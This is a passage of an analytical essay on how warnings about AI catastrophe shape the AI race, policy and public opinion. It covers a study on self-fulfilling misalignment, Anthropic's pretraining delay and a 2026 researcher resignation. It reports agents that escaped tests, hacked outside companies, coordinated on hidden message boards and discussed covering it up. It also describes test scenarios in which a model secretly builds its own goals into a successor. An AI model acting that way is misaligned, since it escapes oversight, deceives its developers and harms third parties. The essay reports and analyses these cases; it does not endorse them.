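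The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this concession is very damaging. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals both to improve their safety practices and to race to superintelligence, and that this is a bad trade if even the best practices are inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still set an example.

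Warnings also brought in money. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, gave OpenAI $30 million. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund of the same name, which reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund shows that a warning about AI can also serve as investment advice, though much of its money probably goes to other shareholders rather than to anyone building a data centre.

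None of this shows how much later powerful AI would have arrived without the warnings. Google was already working on AI, as Altman's email assumed, and Meta has spent heavily without founders who feared extinction. The statements by the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic are good evidence of why they acted, but showing that their fear sped up the field would also require evidence that other companies moved faster because OpenAI and Anthropic existed.

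Fear of catastrophe can also lead a company to keep building AI. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) defended Anthropic by arguing that stopping alone is a bad bet if you think things have, say, an 80 percent chance of going well when you build the AI and 60 percent when somebody else does. That is correct, but several companies can each believe this about themselves, in which case none of them stops, even though they can't all be the safest.

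### What AI learns from reading about AI

A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Some of that text describes AI systems that lie, seek power or resist shutdown. If developers then tell the model that it is an AI assistant, it may behave the way AI systems do in that text. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

In an early experiment from January 2025, Anthropic researchers trained models on invented documents that discussed whether the company's model Claude cheats to get higher scores in training, but contained no examples of it cheating. Models trained on claims that Claude often cheats became more likely to cheat, and those trained on claims that it never does became less likely to. Further training of the kind used for commercial models removed the worst of the cheating.

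In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch so that they could control all of the training text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first was trained on ordinary text. The second was trained on the same text plus invented documents about misbehaving AI, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The third was given extra documents about AI behaving well. For the fourth, the team removed most discussion of AI.

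The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios and asked it to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one. An AI had written the scenarios from articles, interviews and textbooks about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In one scenario, based on Agent-4's plans for Agent-5, the model is designing its own successor and must choose whether to build in its developers' goals or secretly build in its own.

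| What the model read | Misaligned choices, scenarios from articles | Misaligned choices, scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra bad examples raised misaligned choices by only 6 points on the scenarios from articles, even though the team had produced an average of nearly 2,800 bad documents for each of those questions. They had no effect on the scenarios from textbooks, which had no matching documents. Each question had two possible answers, so random choices would score 50 percent, and a score of 51 percent suggests little preference for either answer. The team had the resources to train each model only once, so part of the 6-point difference could be chance.

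The model trained on little text about AI more strongly supports the idea that ordinary discussion does harm. But the filter removed far more than warnings. It flagged more than 9 percent of the text, including neutral discussion of AI and stories about unfriendly non-human characters. That model may have made better choices because its training text contained fewer warnings, or because it contained less information about what an AI might gain by misbehaving.

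The results changed again after the team trained all four models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The model that had read the extra bad examples then made fewer misaligned choices than the one that had read ordinary text. This may be because a model has to recognise bad behaviour before training can teach it to avoid it. But the harm lasted when the team added the bad examples only near the end of the first stage of training.

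The good examples had a much larger and longer-lasting effect. When the researchers told the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The extra training text lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two written answers is very different from acting in the world. Their models were too weak to carry out a complicated deception, and the team did not use some of the training methods that leading companies now rely on. The experiment does not show whether a much larger model would be easier or harder to influence.

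It still gives a worried author some practical guidance. Keeping quiet about misaligned AI would at best help as much as the filter did, which was much less than adding stories in which the AI behaves well. In many of those stories, the AI considers the bad action and then rejects it, so the stories had to describe the danger too. Developers can add such stories without asking anyone to stop publishing warnings.

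### Amodei's six weeks

Warnings can also slow the AI race. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI might soon improve too fast for people to understand or control. They said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together. OpenAI also said the world might at some point need to pace AI development, as Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

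On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to guard the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He also promised that for 14 days after training each new leading model, Anthropic would not use it for research into making AI more capable. He proposed a law requiring all companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

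Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The next day, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Most of the work that leads to more powerful AI goes on during the delay because Anthropic's research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thought the model's estimate was slightly too low. He also estimated the effect of the waiting periods, assuming that companies maintain them throughout the period of rapid progress.

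| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence itself by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. While the newest AI model is on hold, researchers keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. In an earlier essay, Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two.

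The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared that earlier essay to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After the new essay, Häggström (2026) changed the driver's proposed speed from 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

These estimates come from people who want a much longer slowdown. They depend on assumptions about how quickly AI will accelerate its own development, and the AI Futures Project admits that those assumptions are disputed. The estimates also don't count the benefit to security, which was part of the reason Anthropic delayed its training run. Six weeks of security work could be very useful even if the delay postpones superintelligence by only three days.

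It is also hard to know how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company would have turned to other work at that point anyway. Somebody replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. If the delay was real, it is an example of a company giving up time in a race because of the dangers described in the warnings. But Amodei still opposes a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The six-week delay is roughly what one would expect from someone who believes, as he does, in both the danger and the need to race.

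### A hotline with China

The U.S. and Chinese governments also held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). After a summit with President Xi Jinping that week, the White House announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline. China's State Council confirmed this in a statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), using almost the same words but writing "AI" where the White House had written "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology.

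Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel between the two countries. Such a channel also works only if each side believes what the other says. The players in the Proud Prophet war game had a hotline, but it did not prevent catastrophe.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that a human must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also said in the interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead over China. That Monday the US government had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies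 rent in other countries.

The race story has not prevented the United States and China from cooperating, though they are still racing. The talks followed weeks of public calls for stricter rules, which suggests that warnings helped, but Bessent also had a more ordinary worry about Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. In the payoff table, talks help if they make each side less sure that the other is racing. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed, he would have the country restart research but go as slowly as it could without losing to China.

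### Rhetoric or incentives

Even without a story about a race with China, companies have reason to hurry because they want customers, and armed forces because they want better weapons. People who are already in a hurry may tell the race story because they find it useful.

There is good evidence that some tech executives invoke competition with China to seek government money or resist regulation. Sacks says of Washington, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." In 2017, according to Transformer, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors while arguing against restrictions on American companies, two years after he jogged around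 Tiananmen Square to win favour with the Chinese government.

People also use the AI race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants strict limits on selling chips to China so that America stays ahead. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's conclusion suits its business or its existing views, so the story of a race probably doesn't determine which policy it supports.

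The first big restrictions on chip sales to China, in October 2022, are a better example of ideas influencing policy, because they cost a powerful American industry sales and came a month before ChatGPT drew wide public attention to AI. *WIRED* traced the work behind them to a small group of officials, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. According to *Transformer*, fear of a rival reaching AGI first was part of the motive. But officials could also want to keep advanced chips from the Chinese army without being worried about superintelligence.

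To separate these motives, a historian would look for decisions that went against the decision-makers' own interests, and for private papers that gave the same reasons as the public speeches. On the Chinese side, the strongest evidence would be a change of plan soon after an American announcement, with documents citing that announcement as the reason. Such papers can take decades to come out. Cook's reconstruction of the discussions between officials and the BBC about *The War Game* appeared 52 years after they took place.

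## Anthropic researchers say AI could kill everyone, September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining for three years, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press were frightened in private.

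According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon thought Anthropic's safety work was inadequate for the pressure the company was under, though he did not say it was fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that a company in a race eventually has to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing on.

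Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He considered the risk from existing models low. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reported that he was worried about superintelligence that emerges once AI systems help to build their successors. GDN Online noted that he did not spell out how AI would kill everyone.

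Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising very capable AI, as saying of his colleagues that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Senior staff may worry more because they know more about unreleased models. But Anthropic's founders started the company partly because they feared AI, so its most senior people would probably be among the most worried regardless of what the models could do. Another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

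These replies are good evidence for what Coxon said about the beliefs of people who build AI, but much weaker evidence that those beliefs are true. Coxon soon went further and told the BBC that without a slowdown everyone might well die "in the immediate future", whereas his colleagues had confirmed only that people in the laboratories thought it could happen.

### 169 million views

X had counted 169 million views of Coxon's first post by 13 September, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). The Associated Press reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but one person can account for several views. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint, his post drew about 6 million views.

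Coxon was much less senior than Leike, and his argument was not new. The blogger paddo thinks he drew so much attention because his colleagues' replies turned one man's accusation into something closer to a disclosure. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points instead to the public's mood. Polls found that at least 71 percent of Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, so many people already disliked the industry. That summer AI agents had also escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and broken into other companies' systems. All three probably contributed to the attention, but they aren't evidence for or against the 10 percent estimate.

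### Washington and Westminster

Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses beating China in AI, called the warning "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first", quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). President Trump said he had no such concerns, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026).

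Politicians had already begun much of what they now announced. Cruz was working on a safety bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Rozen, also of Reuters, reported that Thune had said in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence before Coxon resigned. More people now joined in, including lawmakers who rarely take part in debates about AI. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported, citing sources, that the Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

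The order of events was similar in Britain, where the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September, hours before Coxon posted. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government declined.

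Other British responses clearly did follow from the posts. Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the prime minister, cited Hubinger when he wrote to Burnham, the United Nations and the OECD to ask for an AI treaty, according to Manx Radio. A parliamentary committee invited Coxon to give evidence. Its chair, Liam Byrne, said that Britain had no safeguards to stop a company from ignoring warnings and releasing a dangerous model (Koopman (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*). By 30 November Burnham was telling MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and could soon improve itself without human direction (Self (2026), in *Burnham*). Much else had happened in AI by then, so Coxon can't have been the only influence on the prime minister's language.

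### A sales pitch, intended or not

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public. The posts shocked the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, but she thought part of the message might be "PR and marketing", according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) found Republicans in Congress who seemed to trust the technology but distrusted the companies so much that they saw the warnings as a money grab. Other critics suspected the big laboratories of inviting regulation that only they could afford to comply with.

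The simplest version of the self-interest charge doesn't fit Coxon's finances. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he called that company irresponsible, which was unlikely to raise its value.

In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement, "intentional or not". If AI can end civilisation, he writes, it can surely handle work emails. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI and need to believe it is extraordinarily powerful.

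Serazio may be right that the warnings impress some investors, but AI stocks fell in the days that followed. Axios described the laboratories as "in full panic" over public hostility, and afraid that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the November elections. A few days of share prices can't settle the matter, and a warning might frighten voters while attracting investors. But even if Serazio is right, whether the warnings help sell AI has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. A drug company that admits to a severe side effect may also be advertising how strong the drug is, and doctors still need to know about the side effect.

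### Data centres, and who counts as an expert

In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, the journalist Lennard (2026) said we could waste a lot of time guessing what executives believe. Whatever they believe, she wrote, talk of extinction is a "highly convenient" way to avoid dealing with the harm AI already does, including its use in war. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She mainly criticised the chief executives who called for a slowdown that week, rather than Coxon.

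The September evidence for the distraction charge is mixed. Cruz spoke of a bill on "catastrophic risks", which fits Lennard's account. But that same week, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal demanded answers from OpenAI about hacking that its agents had already done. If Lichtenberg is right that anger about data centres helped the extinction warning spread, the two concerns may reinforce each other. To show that the warning was a distraction, Lennard would need evidence that campaigns against data centres or military AI lost attention or votes after it.

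In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Ball often objects to the framing of the debate rather than to the probabilities. He thinks the industry has set the terms, and he was dismayed that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best and made so little effort to ask where the claims came from.

Ball is right that training language models doesn't make anyone an expert on extinction. A pretraining researcher knows a lot about how quickly models improve but has no special knowledge of how well a country could survive an engineered disease. But Ball's own examples don't fit well with his claim that the industry imposed the story. He traces it through Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, none of whom was selling AI. Changing the frame also doesn't settle whether an AI system could escape control and do enormous harm.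 At some point the answer will depend on evidence about AI systems.

### No proof and no remedy

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, approved of Coxon's sacrifice but complained that he had offered no evidence or advice. He named no dangerous project, released no emails and proposed no law. A friend who covers the arts asked Forlini what to do about the coming apocalypse, and Forlini found no answer in the posts. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and expected this to lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon wasn't a whistleblower, because he had revealed no private information about either company.

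Krietzberg's point is correct, and Coxon's interview with Axios explains why. Coxon had seen no particular violation to expose. He was alarmed by the race itself, which the companies conduct in public. Readers should therefore judge his post as an argument by someone with inside experience. For the same reason, the statement that "neither company is acting responsibly" is harsher than his evidence about Anthropic could support on its own.

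The complaint that Coxon offered no remedy is less fair. In his sixth post, which paddo quotes, he wrote that a solution "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". That is a drastic proposal, though it is vague about who would impose the ban and how anyone would enforce it. A Daily Wire commentary dismissed him for having a policy, treating his television appearances as an obvious pitch for government regulation.

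But a more detailed account, like the one in *AI 2027*, would have helped. An official who reads Hubinger's post learns that a well-informed person is worried and that Anthropic has no complete plan. The second fact is important, but it doesn't help the official decide which safeguard to fund first.

### The cockroach summer

Futrelle (2026) argued in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, that events had already proved the risk was real. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then admitted that its agents had broken into four companies, and Meta admitted that its agents had broken into one. Futrelle compared these reports to cockroaches, since anyone who sees one can assume there are more.

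A later investigation found that the Hugging Face attack had involved about 1,200 agents. The agents planned it on secret message boards they had built, and discussed how to cover it up. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

This is strong evidence that AI agents can coordinate, deceive and act outside their instructions. It is weaker evidence for extinction, since people found the tens of thousands of messages the agents left behind, and nobody died. Cotra's percentage is an intuitive estimate of how much of the distance has been covered, and the remaining half may be much harder than the first. But she worries that later swarms will hide their activity better and that this may be the last clear warning.

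Cal Newport drew a narrower conclusion from the same incidents. The dangerous agents had hacking tools, few safety checks, models with their guardrails removed, and days to run without supervision. He contrasted them with the coding assistants that millions of people use, citing an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of records from such assistants that found no severe incidents. He proposes that companies stop making this one kind of agent more powerful, and thinks they would lose almost nothing by doing so. This is the specific proposal that Forlini wanted. Whether it would work depends on how long ordinary assistants stay so limited, because customers also want agents that can work for days without help.

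### An exclamation mark and a page of qualifiers

Hubinger's post upset people partly because of its tone. Wennerberg thought it read like office trivia and compared it with a November 2026 post by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris about the AI Futures Project's new forecast. Shlegeris saw "a very real possibility (maybe 20%)" that within a year misaligned AI would prevent people from going about life normally. He counted death, enslavement and collateral damage, such as a major war or the release of biological weapons, among the ways this could happen.

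Wennerberg thinks both men communicated badly, Hubinger by sounding cheerful and Shlegeris by burying a terrifying claim in "dry qualifiers". Joe Bernstein, a New York Times reporter, asked what sort of mind expects an apocalypse and responds with a long, careful post. Wennerberg answers that safety researchers have trained themselves to stay calm, and he suspects that some also get a thrill from the apocalypse that they can't admit to. He finds the protesters of Stop AI, whose posters read "AI WILL KILL US ALL", easier to believe.

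The exclamation mark was probably meant to stress "believe" in Hubinger's "We really do earnestly believe". Coxon had insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt, and Hubinger was supporting him against people who doubted the researchers' sincerity. Readers who didn't know about that dispute saw the exclamation mark after "kill all humans" without this context.

Shlegeris's 20 percent and Hubinger's figure, which covers ten years, are estimates of different outcomes. Shlegeris's would include a war that disrupted everyone's life even if most people survived it. Without his qualifiers, a reader might mistake his 20 percent for a forecast of extinction and conclude that he was many times more pessimistic than Hubinger.

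But qualifiers are easily lost, as Kahn's "about" and "might" often were outside his book. On 16 November, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) printed the same sentence under a headline that left out both the 20 percent and the collateral damage. The article also attributed the sentence to Paul Christiano, probably by mistake, since Wennerberg had quoted it as Shlegeris's five days earlier.

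Warnings that AI could kill everyone seem to give offence whatever their tone. Hubinger sounded flippant, Shlegeris sounded detached, and the audience at a book talk laughed when Wennerberg asked about people who fear extinction. He admits that the Stop AI protesters seem "a little bit mad". If every tone gives offence, the cause may be something other than tone.

### From the words to the conduct

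Kahn could have prevented much of the outrage at *On Thermonuclear War* by cutting the jokes and expressing some grief. A change of tone would not have done the same for Hubinger. If he had written, with great sorrow, that he lay awake over a 10 percent chance that his company's technology would kill every child on Earth, the obvious reply would still be to ask why he kept working there, and his sorrow would give the question more force.

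The speaker's job matters more than the wording. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Because Hubinger works at Anthropic, his estimate is not only a warning but also a description of what his employer is doing. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of catastrophe, and that Boeing didn't know how to fix it.

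Kahn's comparisons with messengers and surgeons don't fit Anthropic, because it trains the kind of system its researchers warn about. Kahn recommended weapons but did not invent the hydrogen bomb.

Newport took the posts as a threat. He wrote that employees of an American company had said they were building what they believed to be a weapon of mass destruction, and had then "declared that they have no interest in stopping". The second claim is wrong, because Hubinger made no such declaration and many AI company employees had asked in July for a way to slow down together. "Threat" isn't quite the right word either, because a threat comes with a demand. The right accusation is recklessness, which means knowingly exposing other people to a serious risk without a good enough reason.

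Newport doesn't think that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves, so he doesn't believe the 10 percent estimate. He can still blame people who do believe it and carry on. A man who fires into a crowd with a gun he thinks is loaded has done something terrible even if the gun is empty. This makes the objection to Anthropic's conduct hard to answer. Lowering the estimate would weaken the objection, but sounding more serious or explaining the uncertainty would not. Proving sincerity wouldn't help either, because the objection is to people who sincerely believe the estimate and carry on.

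Anthropic's best defence is that other people would build the same thing less carefully. The Next Web called this a trap rather than hypocrisy, since everyone involved seems to believe in the danger and nobody thinks they can stop it alone. Coxon described the same reasoning in his posts and resigned over it. On 13 September Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo, a day after publishing an essay that said pacing AI "does not mean halting model training". Paddo concludes from this that the two men never disagreed about the facts. They agree about the danger, but they disagree about whether the world is safer with Anthropic in the race, which is also a question of fact and one that nobody has measured.

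The defence is also stronger for some employees than for others. Coxon's work made models more capable, so his leaving slightly reduced the effort going into the race. If Hubinger left, Anthropic would presumably keep training models, with one fewer person trying to make them safe. Wilkins asked why researchers who believe such things don't spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls". One answer is that the company would repair the damage and the researchers would lose their jobs. But safety researchers also help a company look responsible, which attracts staff and customers.

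Anger at the conduct can also drive specialists into secrecy, as Kahn feared. Coxon said that executives were already softening their language for the press. If a researcher is vilified nationwide after admitting that his company has no plan, the next one may keep quiet, and the public will know less about the same risk. Critics can avoid this by directing their demands at the company instead of attacking the researcher for his candour.

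Anthropic's official response also concerned its conduct. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that the company cited its tests for dangerous abilities and its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow development or strengthen its safeguards. The Next Web had pointed out that Anthropic abandoned one of the policy's unilateral commitments in February.

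## What experiments show about vivid detail and judgment

A detailed story of how AI might kill everyone would have given readers of Coxon's and Hubinger's posts something to check. It might also have made extinction seem more likely, even though each added event makes the whole story less likely.

### Poland and the forecasters

Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events.

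Those estimates can't both be right, because any future that contains both events also contains the suspension. Judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy. It is especially common when one event would explain the other. People notice how naturally an invasion would lead to a suspension of relations, and this raises their estimate of how likely both are to happen.

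Adding a motive can also make a crime seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a meek businessman who had been convicted of smuggling and asked students to rank several crimes he might have committed. Only 23 percent thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict. The figure was 50 percent when the statement added that he killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police. The motive excludes killings for any other reason, so it should have made the statement less likely. In similar problems, a motive tended to have this effect when it was believable but not one readers would have thought of themselves.

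The Istanbul result doesn't show which group of forecasters was wrong. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted himself. Those who had not thought of Poland may have learned of a real way for relations to collapse, and 0.47 percent may have been the better estimate. Tversky and Kahneman accept scenarios as a way to stimulate the imagination and to show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

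Small changes to a question can prevent many of these errors. When students estimated percentages for a health survey of men, 65 percent gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 31 percent when the researchers first asked what percentage of the men were over 55, to 25 percent when they asked for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11 percent when they did both. Someone writing an AI scenario could try something similar by asking readers to imagine 100 futures and say in how many of them each step happens.

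### Ten steps or twenty routes

Suppose a catastrophe needs ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. Even at 90 percent per step, it is only about 35 percent. A reader who finds each step believable can easily miss how much less likely the whole story is.

Years before he co-wrote the story of Sable, Yudkowsky argued in *Burdensome Details* that each detail in a prediction needs its own evidence, and that merely sounding right adds nothing to the case. When an imaginary futurist in the essay predicts an arms race, Yudkowsky interrupts to ask, "how do you know it will be China?"

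But many small risks can also add up to a larger danger than people expect. Suppose there are twenty independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 1 percent chance. The chance of avoiding all of them is 0.99 to the twentieth power, or about 82 percent, which leaves about an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. That is more than the risk from the ten-step story, although a critic could fairly call each of the twenty routes far-fetched. Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios also lead people to underestimate this kind of risk. A plan's success through a series of likely steps makes a better story than its possible failure in any of many unlikely ways.

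Real routes to an AI catastrophe would not be independent, because many of them require the same powerful, misaligned system. If there are twenty routes, each with a 1 percent chance, the total risk ranges from 1 percent, if a single cause would set off all or none of them, to 20 percent, if no two could happen together. Someone who reads a single scenario can therefore overestimate the chance of that story and underestimate the total risk of a catastrophe. Marcus multiplies the probabilities of the steps in *AI 2027*, which corrects only the overestimate.

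### What people can picture

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group was then more likely to expect the result it had imagined.

Imagining an event can make it seem less likely if the event is hard to picture. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease that was spreading on their campus. Some read about familiar symptoms such as headaches and muscle aches, while others read about vague ones such as an inflamed liver. Imagining that they had the disease made students think they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were familiar, but less likely when the symptoms were vague.

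This is a problem for people who warn about superintelligence. An AI that wins by a method no human has thought of is, like the inflamed liver, much harder to picture than a mushroom cloud. Readers who are asked to imagine it with too little detail may end up less worried than before. Neither the difficulty of imagining a catastrophe nor the vividness of a story about it is evidence of how likely it is. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* praised the "wonderful stories" in books about superintelligence but said that being easy to talk about doesn't make something the greatest risk.

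Stories can help people think of possibilities they would otherwise miss. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), people named ways in which medical AI could do harm. Among those who hadn't read a story, 79 percent of answers involved worse health, loss of services or invasions of privacy. By the study's measure, the variety of their answers was equivalent to about 5 equally common kinds of harm, compared with nearly 8 for people who read a story and 13 for people who also discussed it. Political and cultural harms came up only in the discussions. The study measured the variety of harms people named, so this result can't show whether they judged any of them accurately.

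### Fear and something to do about it

A 2015 analysis by the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, covering 127 articles and more than 27,000 people, found that frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by a modest average of 0.29 standard deviations. If you picked one person who had seen a frightening message and one who had not, the first would have moved further in the intended direction about 58 percent of the time. The team found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired, although many campaigners worry that frightening people will make them stop listening.

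The messages worked better when they also told people about something effective they could do. A health campaign can easily recommend a vaccine or a test, but finding such a step is much harder with extinction, because no individual can protect themselves from superintelligence. Forlini's friend had run into this problem with Coxon's posts. A writer could ask readers to send letters supporting a particular law, though few would expect their own letter to decide whether it passed.

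A message's advice only has to seem effective to persuade people. Kennedy's 1961 Berlin speech persuaded people to rush for advice on shelters, regardless of whether sheltering in a basement would have saved them.

A change in behaviour does not show that people were frightened in proportion to the danger. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a critique of fictional scenarios published by the Brookings Institution, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn that frightened people tend to confuse what is possible with what is probable. They may react in much the same way to a 1 percent risk as to a 30 percent risk.

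### The better bomb

Large numbers cause the opposite problem, because people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. The psychologist Paul Slovic calls this psychic numbing. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic and colleagues, 2026) studied it with 2,957 American adults, who read about an imaginary ground war against Iran that the United States was going to win. They could continue the war, in which case more American soldiers would die, or end it sooner by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Half of them read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and the other half read that it would kill 2 million.

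Support for the bomb was 31.6 percent when it would kill 100,000 people and only 4 points lower, at 27.6 percent, when it would kill 2 million. The death toll made more difference when more American lives were at stake. With 40,000 soldiers at risk, support was 50 percent at the lower death toll and 35.9 percent at the higher one.

The researchers then let everyone choose between the ground war and either bomb. Among people who had started with the larger bomb, support for a nuclear attack of some kind rose from 27.6 to 40 percent. One participant called the smaller bomb "kind of like a bargain".

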